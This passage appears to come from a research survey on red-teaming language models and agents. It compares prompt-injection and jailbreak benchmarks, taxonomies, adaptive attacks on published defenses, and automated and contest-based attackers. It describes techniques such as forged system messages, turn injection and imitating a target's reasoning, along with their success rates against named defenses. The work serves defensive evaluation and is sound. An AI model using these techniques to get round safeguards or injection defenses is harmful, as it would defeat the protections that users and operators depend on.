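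A template also fixes the position of the attacker's text, which can be badly chosen. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo example in which a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the information needed to pay it. The agent fails the user's task even if it ignores the attacker.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, measured how much an injection's placement matters by giving 13 models identical injections either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 went the other way, from 54.9% to 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was more vulnerable with one placement was less vulnerable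 with the other.

Most of the models had no large weakness that testing tool outputs alone would miss. Taking the worse result from the two places raised attackers' success rate by only 1.4 points for the median model, although the mean rise was 9.1 points. But a buyer who compared two models on tool outputs alone could easily have picked the one that was weaker overall.

### Having a model fill a grid

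In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) at Meta, University College London and Oxford automated the writing of attacks. They used a grid of ten risk categories, such as self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role-play. The risk categories expanded on the taxonomy behind Llama Guard, Meta's content filter, so the test again shared categories with a defense.

Their program fills the grid's 100 cells by repeating these steps:

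1. It picks an existing prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, favoring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the new cell's risk and once to fit its style.
3. The program discards the result if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the less safe answer keeps the cell.

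After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against two Llama models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The method needs no human-written attacks to start from.

However, the prompts in a full grid may be nearly the same. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check on wording, the success rate rose to 99%, but overlap between prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The program had put nearly the same successful prompts in many cells. Even with the check, nothing verifies that a prompt uses its cell's style. The researchers left out a classifier for this because it might be inaccurate. They did check the risk category in one of their two success measures, in which Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the assigned category.

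The number of successful attacks also depends heavily on the judge. The team wrote 1,000 prompts for 100 harmful behaviors from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Coverage, measured as the share of behaviors with a successful attack, was 41% with Llama Guard as the judge and 7% with JailbreakBench's own classifier.

*RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor to *Rainbow Teaming*, keeps several prompts in each cell instead of one. This gives testers more variety within categories, but they still choose the categories in advance, so there is no cell for an attack style they didn't list.

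### Six benchmarks on one matrix

A single benchmark can be narrow without much harm if others test what it leaves out. Iyer and colleagues checked whether this happens. Working by hand from the documentation of public benchmarks, they marked which of the 24 cells in their matrix of 507 attack types the benchmarks test. They counted a cell as fully covered if a benchmark has at least five methods in it or a set of tests dedicated to it, and as partly covered if there are fewer methods.

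The main audit covers three benchmarks. HarmBench tests jailbreaks with 18 attack methods and covers four cells, all in the row for safety bypass. It covers two of these, instructional and cross-modal attacks, only partly. InjecAgent, which has 1,054 cases, and AgentDojo both test injections planted in outside data, and they cover the same two cells, one for hijacking and one for information theft.

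HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover six of 24 cells (25%), or four if partial coverage doesn't count. HarmBench shares no cells with the two agent benchmarks. Iyer and colleagues' table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells, although they sometimes write that none of the three benchmarks overlap. When they added three more jailbreak benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, the total stayed at six.

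None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption or attacks on model internals. Published attacks of both kinds can be strong. One makes reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly, so a judge that reads only the answers would miss it. Another suppresses the tokens a model uses to refuse. It succeeded on 96% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 69% for GCG, which several of the benchmarks include.

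#### The same data as 25% and 80%

Iyer and colleagues also mention that coverage is about 80% if one counts attack types instead of cells. The six covered cells hold 78, 108, 125, 53, 45 and 0 attack types:

(78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45 + 0) / 507 = 409 / 507 ≈ 81%

The table shows why the two percentages are so far apart.

| Part of the matrix | Cells | Share of cells | Attack types | Share of attack types |
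|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by HarmBench | 4 | 17% | 364 | 72% |
| Covered by InjecAgent and AgentDojo | 2 | 8% | 45 | 9% |
| Service disruption and model internals | 9 | 38% | 53 | 10% |
| Other cells with no test | 9 | 38% | 45 | 9% |

The 25% figure gives every combination of target and technique the same weight, whether researchers have described 125 attacks of that kind or none. It is the better figure for someone who wants to know how many distinct kinds of threat have any public test. Iyer and colleagues prefer it because they think some combinations contain few attack types only because researchers have neglected them. But the figure depends on how they divided the techniques. If they had merged several into one, the percentage could have been higher with the same tests.

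The 81% is the share of known attack types that fall in a cell where at least one benchmark tests something. The share of attack types that benchmarks test is far lower. HarmBench's four cells hold 364 attack types, and its 18 methods could match only about 5% of them if each method stood for one type. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a method such as replaying human-written jailbreaks can include several types. The 81% also depends on counting two partly covered cells. Without them, it drops to 278 of 507, or 55%.

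#### Data theft with no attack types

One of the covered cells, information theft through indirect injection, is empty and adds nothing to the 409. Yet InjecAgent alone has 544 such cases (32 data-stealing attacks, each paired with 17 user tasks), more than half of that benchmark.

Iyer and colleagues classified attacks in two ways. They used their taxonomy to classify attack types and the methods in jailbreak benchmarks. The attacks in agent benchmarks did not match individual entries in the taxonomy, so the researchers classified these directly by technique and goal. As a result, the audit could count an attack that steals data through a planted instruction as data theft, while the taxonomy listed similar attacks under hijacking.

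The inconsistency has little effect on the main result. With the taxonomy alone, coverage would have been five of 24 cells, or 21%. Moving some of the 45 hijacking attacks into the empty cell would not change the 409, because benchmarks cover both cells.

### Six ways to write an injection

Damianakis and Psounis instead audited benchmarks by how their injections are written, using the six classes of PIAtlas. They counted a benchmark as covering a class if at least 5% of its templates used that class. Four benchmarks commonly used to evaluate agent defenses each covered two to four classes. The table gives the percentage of templates that use each class. For comparison, it also includes two broader collections, CyberSecEval and a small set of examples from a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues.

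| Source | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
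| CyberSecEval | 154 | 92 | 13 | 18 | 27 | 26 | 14 | 6 |
| Greshake and colleagues | 20 | 100 | 85 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 6 |

None of the four agent benchmarks has a template with scenario framing, such as a persona or a fiction. This gap is worrying because Maple and colleagues found that role-play and templates were the most successful jailbreak category in their benchmark. However, what works on a chatbot may not work as well on an agent reading a web page.

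The 5% rule is easier for small benchmarks to meet. AgentDyn counts as covering obfuscation with one template out of 11, and AgentDojo with three out of 36, while ASB would need 100. More templates do not mean more variety here, since ASB has by far the most templates but is tied with InjecAgent for the fewest classes.

The two audits differ widely on AgentDojo's coverage, which is two of 24 cells in the vendor's matrix (8%) and four of six classes in PIAtlas (67%). Iyer and colleagues put all its attacks in one column because they all arrive in outside data, while Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks by their wording and ignore the route. A red team that wanted to extend AgentDojo would learn from the matrix to add attacks that waste the agent's resources, and from PIAtlas to add personas and fictions. It would not learn from either audit to move the injections into tool descriptions,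 the change that reordered so many models for Sakib and colleagues, because the matrix treats both places as indirect injection and PIAtlas doesn't classify attacks by delivery.

### Why so many tests leave out the same attacks

Benchmark designers often leave attacks out on purpose. Maple and colleagues state that they exclude agents, images and multi-turn conversations. *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, omits attacks on availability because its designers think that stealing or altering data is harder to notice and pays attackers better. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) limits the attacker to what a seller or reviewer could do on a shopping site, and argues that benchmarks with more powerful attackers exaggerate the danger. These are good reasons for an individual benchmark to be narrow, but they don't explain why six benchmarks left the same row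 and column empty.

Tests leave out some attacks because they are hard to grade. Debenedetti and colleagues check attacks with ordinary code that inspects the final state of the simulated workplace, such as whether money reached the attacker's account. They avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection might fool it too. This is a sound choice, but it favors attacks that leave a clear trace. Maple and colleagues lost a whole category because of a grading problem.

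The difficulty of grading is a weaker explanation for the lack of tests on service disruption. Iyer and colleagues point out that such tests need measurements of tokens, delay and cost, which none of the six benchmarks records. But a program can count tokens far more reliably than a judge can recognize a harmful answer. It seems more likely that the designers set out to measure harmful content and unauthorized actions and weren't thinking about cost.

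AgentDojo comes close to measuring disruption. Debenedetti and colleagues report how often agents still complete the user's task during an attack, and suggest reading this as resistance to denial of service. Most models' scores fell by 10 to 25 points. Some of the loss may come from injected text overwriting information the task needed, and the attacks weren't designed to disrupt anything, so this measure is a poor substitute for a dedicated test of disruption.

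To run many attacks on model internals, a tester has to read or alter the model's internal activity, and companies that sell access to their models don't usually allow that. A benchmark that works by sending prompts can't include these attacks, however broad its list is.

Research fashion probably explains more. By Iyer and colleagues' count, 92% of the distinct attacks in papers from the second half of 2023 aimed at safety bypass and 5% at hijacking. In the first half of 2026, the shares were 74% and 16%. All six benchmarks date from 2023 or 2024, so their designers chose from a literature that was mostly about jailbreaks. The audit compares their choices with a list of attacks that runs to 2026, which makes the designers look more careless than they were.

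Agent benchmarks probably lack attacks that use personas and fictions because researchers reuse wordings that have worked before, as Debenedetti and colleagues did when they chose their main attack for AgentDojo. Scope, grading and access don't explain the gap. An injection framed as a scenario would fit the same slot in AgentDojo as any other, and the same code could grade it. Role-play jailbreaks were also already well known by 2024.

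These cases offer little evidence that a defender's viewpoint caused the gaps. AgentDojo came from ETH Zurich and a company, Invariant Labs, and its narrow wording seems to have been chosen for convenience. A security vendor's matrix, with a defense in every column, revealed the lack of tests for service disruption. A defense had the clearest influence on Rainbow Teaming, which took its risk categories, but not its attack styles, from a filter's taxonomy.

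### Newer tests for the empty cells

Some tests for service disruption now exist. Iyer and colleagues cite one, BenchOverflow (2026), which measures how much plain-text prompts can inflate the length of a model's output. They use it as evidence that the attacks work but don't include it among the six benchmarks they audit. Their finding of no coverage therefore holds for those six benchmarks but not for the whole field.

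*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests one defense against three attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, and records token use and the share of tasks completed. One attack keeps adding text to what the agent must read. At that attack's highest intensity, the defense cut consumption from about 221,000 tokens to 189,000. The saving was smaller against another attack, which uses errors to trap the agent in loops, where consumption fell from about 180,000 tokens to 165,000. These are the measurements Iyer and colleagues asked for, but others can't easily use a study of one defense and three attacks as a benchmark to compare systems.

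A common benchmark for resource consumption attacks may take a long time to develop. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) review these attacks on text models, reasoning models, models that handle images, and agents. They find that researchers use inconsistent terms and make different assumptions about the attacker. Many of the attacks on text models also require access to the model's internals, so testers can't run them directly on commercial systems.

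Other benchmarks include attacks on "availability", but these often differ from what Iyer and colleagues call service disruption. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) combines 9 user goals with 24 attacker goals and words every goal two ways, giving 864 tests of agents that use a computer. Its availability goals target the data and functions of the user's own machine. *AgentHijack* (2026) has 15 attacker goals, some concerning availability, and delivers them through images. If an attacker tricks an agent into deleting a file, the user loses the file but the agent still works. Iyer and colleagues would classify that as hijacking, because the agent carried out an action, and reserve service disruption for attacks that make the model itself slow, expensive or useless. *AgentHijack* therefore adds most clearly to another untested cell, hijacking through images.

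*Who Pays the Price?* comes closer because it scores both whether a web agent obeys the attacker and whether it keeps running stably under attack. None of these newer tests covers attacks on model internals.

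## How untested categories affect scores and training

A test that leaves out some kinds of attack can give a system too high a robustness score. It can also weaken later models, because developers train them on the attacks that red teams find.

### Worst-class robustness

A system is only as robust as its resistance to the kind of attack it handles worst, since an attacker needs just one kind that works. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express this as an inequality. Let C be the full set of attack classes and S the classes that a test includes. Let R_c be the share of scenarios that the system survives when a best-effort attacker may use only class c. Then

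min R_c over the classes in S ≥ min R_c over the classes in C

Leaving a class out of S can raise the smallest value but can't lower it. The test therefore gives the true minimum if S includes the class with the smallest value, and too high a value otherwise.

Suppose a red team has 100 scenarios in which someone tries to get misuse advice from the online pharmacy's assistant, and best-effort attackers would get these results:

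| Class | Scenarios broken | Scenarios survived |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded requests | 10 | 90 |
| False claims of authority | 30 | 70 |
| Forged system messages | 60 | 40 |

The assistant's worst-class robustness is 40%, against forged system messages. A team with no category for those messages would report 70%, while a team that left out encoded requests instead would still report 40%.

Even 40% may be too high, because a real attacker can choose a different attack class for each scenario. If the 60 scenarios where forged messages work include every scenario where another class works, the assistant survives 40. If no scenario is vulnerable to more than one class, the attacker succeeds in all 100 (10 + 30 + 60).

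The inequality applies to the minimum, but benchmarks usually report an average. The average ASR here, as a share of scenarios, is 33% over all three classes. It falls to 20% without forged messages and rises to 45% without encoded requests, so omitting a category can raise or lower the average. Changes in an omitted class also don't affect the average. If the pharmacy fixed or worsened its problem with forged messages, the benchmark without them would still give 20%.

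### Missing categories and weak effort

Few red teams make a best effort even in the classes they include. Suppose the pharmacy's red team has no category for forged messages and tries the other two classes with a handful of saved prompts. It breaks 5 scenarios with encoded requests and 15 with false claims of authority, so it reports 85%, which is 45 points above the true worst-class value. Weak effort accounts for 15 of those points, because a better attempt at the same two classes would have lowered the score to 70%. The missing category accounts for the other 30. The team could fix the weak effort with more attempts and better wording, but it needs a new category to remove the remaining error.

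Damianakis and Psounis illustrate the inequality with two results from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of a set of tool-use scenarios at 150 attempts. It survived in only 36% of the same scenarios when the attacker had to use turn injection, a form of structural spoofing.

These figures are better evidence of weak effort than of a missing category. The general attacker was free to use turn injection, so a perfect one would have held the model to 36% or less. The actual attacker fell 24 points short of that. The two rates don't show whether it used turn injection badly or never tried it. If it never tried, the category was permitted but untested, and a list of permitted techniques would have hidden this. Testers who use an automated attacker therefore need to work out coverage from the attacks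 it actually wrote.

#### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much effort can matter. The researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically used fixed sets of known attacks or generic automated attacks with small computing budgets.

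For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work and let it adapt. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote candidate texts, scored them against the defended system and used the scores to write better ones. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

| Type of defense | Defense | Share of test cases broken by automated adaptive attacks |
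|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% each |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check on the model's behavior | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
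| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates aren't comparable between defenses, because the researchers mostly kept the benchmark from each defense's own paper. They are still far higher than the rates for static attacks, which succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, the automated search broke 69% and human contestants broke all of them. For the contestants, a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of people succeeded.

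Most of this evidence points to weak effort in the original tests. Nasr and colleagues write that they proposed no fundamentally new attack and that existing ideas were enough when applied carefully. Against prompt-based defenses, they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the defense. One attack that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the model had to finish before the user's task, a technique they call common. MetaSecAlign's 2% came from AgentDojo, whose templates already cover four of the six PIAtlas classes, so a missing class is not the obvious reason its figure rose to 96%.

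The original tests may also have missed some categories of attack. Against the defenses that rely on training, the reinforcement learning attacker mostly succeeded by impersonating system-level prompts, which suggests that the training had not prepared the models for that technique. But the new attacks differed from the original tests in both technique and effort, so either could explain their success. To separate the two causes, someone would have to give an adaptive attacker a large budget and confine it to the categories in the original test.

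A test labeled "adaptive" may not reflect the attackers' best effort either. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of the same defenses on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which introduces a defense called ReTA. The most successful static attack on each defense had an average ASR of 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack averaged 41.8%. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign reached at most 50%, far below the 71% to 96% that Nasr and colleagues achieved, though on different models. Part of the rise from static to adaptive may also come from easier cases, because the static figure is based on 420 cases and the adaptive figure on 40 that the researchers chose because they were vulnerable.

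### Breaking many scenarios in few ways

An adaptive attacker may break most scenarios with only a few techniques. Damianakis and Psounis built an automated attacker, AutoPI, to look for many. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for every sub-technique in the PIAtlas taxonomy. The same model also acts as a judge, diagnosing why an injection failed, and uses the diagnosis to rewrite it.

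They compared two strategies on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. One sweeps the taxonomy. It tries the fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo, then one injection for each of 132 sub-techniques, then three rewrites of each failure:

1 + 132 + (3 × 132) = 529 attempts

The other strategy spends its whole budget rewriting AgentDojo's fixed attack. With 529 attempts per scenario, rewriting broke 67.0% of the scenarios and the sweep broke 42.9%. But the successful rewrites used only 20 of the 34 techniques in PIAtlas, while the sweep's successful attacks used 31. Of the successful rewrites, 99% kept at least one technique from the original attack.

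Damianakis and Psounis also ran other attackers, including Climbing the Hill, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance. In the table, attack success rate (ASR) is the share of scenarios the attacker broke with no more compute than the full sweep, and coverage is the number of techniques that succeeded at least once. The coverage figures for Climbing the Hill and PIMiner come from longer runs, which favors them.

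| Attacker | ASR | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one attack (up to 601 attempts) | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, sweep without rewrites | 24.4% | 26 |

More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. The sweep without rewrites broke fewer than a third as many scenarios but used more techniques. AutoPI has an advantage on coverage because it writes its injections from the same taxonomy used to count them, though the evaluation included checks for this.

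The narrow attackers are more useful for a robustness score. Testing Qwen3.6-35B with only the full sweep would suggest that it survives 57% of scenarios, but it survives only 16% against Climbing the Hill. Adding breadth to a narrow attacker also changed the score little. AutoPI's two strategies together broke 70.6% of scenarios, only 2.4 points more than rewriting alone, even though the sweep added twelve techniques.

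Testing many kinds of attack would probably matter more after the developer retrained the model. If that training taught the model to resist AgentDojo's fixed attack and everything resembling it, the rewriting strategy might produce almost no successful attacks while a dozen other techniques still worked. This is a prediction, because Damianakis and Psounis have not trained a model on AutoPI's attacks.

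The AutoPI coverage figure also doesn't give the worst-class value in the inequality. AutoPI tries the sub-techniques in a fixed order and stops at the first success in each scenario, so it doesn't measure how often each class would succeed on its own. The coverage figure also counts a technique that worked once the same as one that worked in hundreds of scenarios.

The narrow strategy depends on a good starting attack. On another benchmark, IPI Arena, AgentDojo's fixed attack broke none of the 41 scenarios. After 529 attempts, rewrites of that attack had broken 12 scenarios and the sweep had broken 14.

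AutoPI's advantage over other attackers is small on a harder target, Claude Haiku 5.5. Damianakis and Psounis report that its attack success rate was 20% to 50% higher than the others', but that is a difference of one or two scenarios. AutoPI's full sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios, while Climbing the Hill and PIMiner each broke 5. AutoDojo broke 4 of the 57 it could attempt, and AutoPI broke 6 of those 57.

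#### Counting vulnerabilities instead of techniques

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra et al., 2026) reports a similar divergence using a different unit. The program it describes, developed mostly at Google, looks for weaknesses in agents and counts each working combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and an injection location as one unique vulnerability. An example would be an unauthorized email triggered by a false action item in a calendar.

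ASPIRE uses two language model "experts" to decide what to test next. The Explore expert looks for new combinations, and the Exploit expert repeats and extends those that look promising. The researchers also ran each expert alone. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of executed tests that succeeded.

| Version | ASR | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
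| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Someone choosing between the single experts by ASR would have picked the one that found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The experts together did best on both measures, so the two didn't have to conflict. The count of 81 doesn't mean 81 ways of writing an injection, because one method that works in a calendar, an email and a web page counts three times.

The choice of measure can change which defense looks best. On AgentDojo, the classifier PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's attack success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed more of the unique vulnerabilities in ASPIRE's results, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard. Neither defense reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

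He and colleagues also ran three other automated attackers, which succeeded in at most 0.7% of their tests. ASPIRE succeeded in 15.9% to 54.1%, depending on the benchmark, the type of agent and the model that wrote the attacks. They attribute the difference to searching over the agent's whole workflow instead of the wording of an attack. However, ASPIRE also writes the user's harmless request, while the attackers from earlier papers had to use fixed requests. It is useful for a developer to know that an agent fails when a user asks it to "handle follow-ups" from a calendar, but a real attacker can't make the user ask that. The gap in success rates therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from trying more kinds of attack.

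### Narrow attacks as training data

Developers often reuse successful attacks to train the next model. If an automated attacker is rewarded only for success, it tends to repeat what already works, and the training data then contains many versions of a few attacks. This can happen even without a defender's list of categories.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at OpenAI to attack other models. The model learned by self-play, in which the attacker earns a reward for breaking a defender and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies.

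The researchers then trained attackers against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack would work on all of them. In one run with nine defenders, they tested the attacks that had succeeded against each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them to each model. Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks mainly by reading them, and did not count techniques against a taxonomy.

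A model can do very badly on a kind of attack missing from its training. In one that GPT-Red discovered, the attacker writes text that imitates the target's own reasoning, and the target treats the instruction in it as its own. PIAtlas would class this as structural spoofing, which most of the earlier taxonomies had no category for. OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 substantial robustness training, but without attacks from strong automated red teamers, and it resisted only 5.2% of these attacks when they were typed as chat messages. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in other ways too, but general progress seems unlikely to explain most of a 90-point change.

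#### The ReTA pilot

In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues, who developed ReTA, trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks and attacks from RL-Hammer, a program that learns to write successful injections. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered around two templates. InjecAgent, a family of attacks the model had not seen, succeeded in 25.7% of cases before training and 30.7% after.

Damianakis and Psounis cite this as a case where adding clustered attacks to training raised ASR. But the 25.7% seems to come from the model before any of this training, because the other "before" figure in the same passage matches the undefended model's result. If so, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RL-Hammer's attacks from the effect of the fixed attacks or training in general.

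On average, the training helped against unseen attacks:

| Measure | Before training | After training | After training with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of the InjecAgent family | 25.7% | 30.7% | Not given |
| Average ASR of unseen static attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| ASR of an adaptive search | 57.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed with no attack | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |

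The five-point rise is therefore an exception to a general improvement, but the improved model also completed fewer ordinary tasks. In the last column, the researchers also taught the model to reason about whether its next action followed from the user's request. This lowered the success rate of unseen attacks much further, so a developer can improve generalization by changing what the model learns to do, as well as by varying the attacks.

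He and colleagues also tested the effect of variety more directly. They ran RL-Hammer for five phases, with and without a reward for strategies that differed from those in earlier attacks. After each phase, they trained a fresh defender on the new attacks and tested it on another unseen family, ChatInject. Without the reward, ChatInject's ASR rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trends support a reward for variety, but the run with the reward only ended at 20%, the same ASR as the other run had after its first phase.

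*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026), a jailbreak study that Damianakis and Psounis cite, held the amount of training data constant, which the pilot did not. It found that models resisted unseen attacks better when the data covered more of the skills that attackers use.

#### Training that covers one delivery route

Training a model to resist injections through one delivery route can also leave it vulnerable through another. Damianakis and Psounis report an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026). After Anthropic trained the model to recognize injections in tool results, early snapshots became more likely to follow instructions that an attacker had planted in text pasted by the user.

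This may be because the model learned to distrust tool results in particular, and took anything in the user's message as coming from the user. If so, a customer who pastes a seller's email into the pharmacy's chat and asks for a summary would be at greater risk than before the training. Covering more PIAtlas techniques might not have prevented this, because PIAtlas doesn't classify attacks by how they reach the model. A developer could train on all 34 techniques only in tool results, and so have full coverage of PIAtlas, but still create this problem.

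### When training generalizes

Training on a few types of attack sometimes protects against others, as it did for image classifiers in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. SecAlign, a method for training language models to ignore injections, used two simple types of attack, and its developers reported that the trained model also resisted stronger types it had not seen. Nasr and colleagues later broke its successor, MetaSecAlign, with a 96% attack success rate. SecAlign's protection may therefore generalize to the attacks its developers tried, but not to an attacker who adapts.

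Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection. Training made models meaningfully more robust only when developers kept searching for new attacks as the model improved, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for. Searching more thoroughly within one category therefore doesn't remove the need to cover the others.

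OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 are the strongest evidence of generalization in this group. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset in each domain out of training, along with every task in which an agent writes software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out set, and as many as 89% in one. It also resisted every human-written attack from a 2025 competition, where the one apparent success was a grading error.

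The training was broad, so the result doesn't show that training on a few attack types is enough. The researchers describe some of the held-out attacks as unseen classes, but they split the held-out attacks from the training data by strength and setting. The same technique could therefore appear in an email during training and in a code file during the test. The competition attacks are better evidence because other people wrote them, but the set is fixed and was not adapted to GPT-5.6.

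GPT-Red's training had limits that could carry over to the models it helps train. The attacker could usually change only one tool response or a few unimportant files, so training gave it little incentive to learn attacks that spread an instruction across several sources. It also trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. GPT-Red beat human red teamers on the competition's scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find classes of attack that it does not try.

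## Categories drawn from attack contests

A developer can look for attacks missing from its own list by inviting outsiders to attack its system. In an attack contest, organizers set a target and a goal, offer prizes and collect whatever people send. To turn thousands of uncategorized texts into a taxonomy, the organizers must decide which attacks succeeded, which are duplicates and which belong together, so their decisions shape the taxonomy along with the contestants' ideas.

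### From 271,588 attempts to 27 strategies

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that the AI security company Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the reply to the user. For example, an email assistant might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

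Participants could try an attack and see the response before they asked for a judgment. The organizers removed exact duplicates, meaning the same text sent to the same model in the same scenario. That left 271,588 attempts, of which participants submitted 67,634 for judging. There were 8,648 successes, or 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of judged submissions. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

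The researchers then turned the attacks into categories:

1. A language model tagged each submission with up to eight strategies, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions.
2. A program grouped these descriptions by similarity into nearly 1,000 clusters.
3. A language model read ten random descriptions from each cluster and wrote a name and summary for it.
4. Another model cut the list of clusters down to a short one, which the researchers edited to reach 27 strategies.
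5. The researchers assigned the 27 strategies back to all the attempts, at an average of four per attempt.

A rare idea can easily disappear in the third step. An average cluster holds about 150 descriptions. If three of them describe something new, a random draw of ten will miss all three about 81% of the time. The new idea survives only if the program gives it its own cluster and nobody later merges that cluster into a larger one.

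The list also gives little guidance on what to test first. Attempts that used the most successful strategy, forged reasoning steps, succeeded 4.3% of the time, not far above the overall rate of 3.2%. The best strategies also varied by type of agent, and only one ranked in the top three for more than one type.

### HackAPrompt, Tensor Trust and Gandalf

The older HackAPrompt list draws on published papers as well as the contest it is named after. In *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) collected more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 people, who competed for $37,500 in prizes. Contestants had to make one of three models print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key instead of following its instructions, such as to translate a sentence. The researchers compiled their 29 techniques by merging overlapping ones from published papers and adding only those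 contest attacks that nobody had described before. GPT-4 then sorted 1,000 of the prompts, and its labels agreed with the researchers' about 75% of the time.

One of the contest's additions, context overflow, shows how scoring can produce a technique. ChatGPT tended to keep writing after the required phrase, which made the answer invalid. Contestants found that they could pad a prompt with thousands of tokens until the model had room for only a few words. Long prompts lost points, but a win against ChatGPT counted double, so padding was still worthwhile. The weakness was real, but extra text after the answer would hardly matter to an attacker trying to get a customer's address.

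*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) relied more on the submissions themselves. Players of an online game protected a pretend bank account with a prompt and tried to break into other players' accounts. The game produced 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct. A program that looks for words occurring together found 41 topics in 3,912 successful attacks. The researchers dropped the unclear topics and merged similar ones, leaving 16 strategies.

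Some of these strategies are hard to use outside the game. In one, the attacker asks the model to play a sentient door with a new access code. Another relies on a rare token that confused GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model players could attack. A red team testing the online pharmacy's assistant would have to generalize "sentient door" to role-play, a category already on most lists.

Gandalf, Lakera's password game, has a simpler success test. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) released 279,000 attacks from the game, labeled by whether the player had extracted the password. They argue that judging prompts by how malicious they look makes defenses seem better than they are, because a defense can block obvious attempts and miss subtle ones that work. All of these researchers worked at Lakera, so a taxonomy drawn from a contest can also be built by defenders.

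### A literature taxonomy tried out on students

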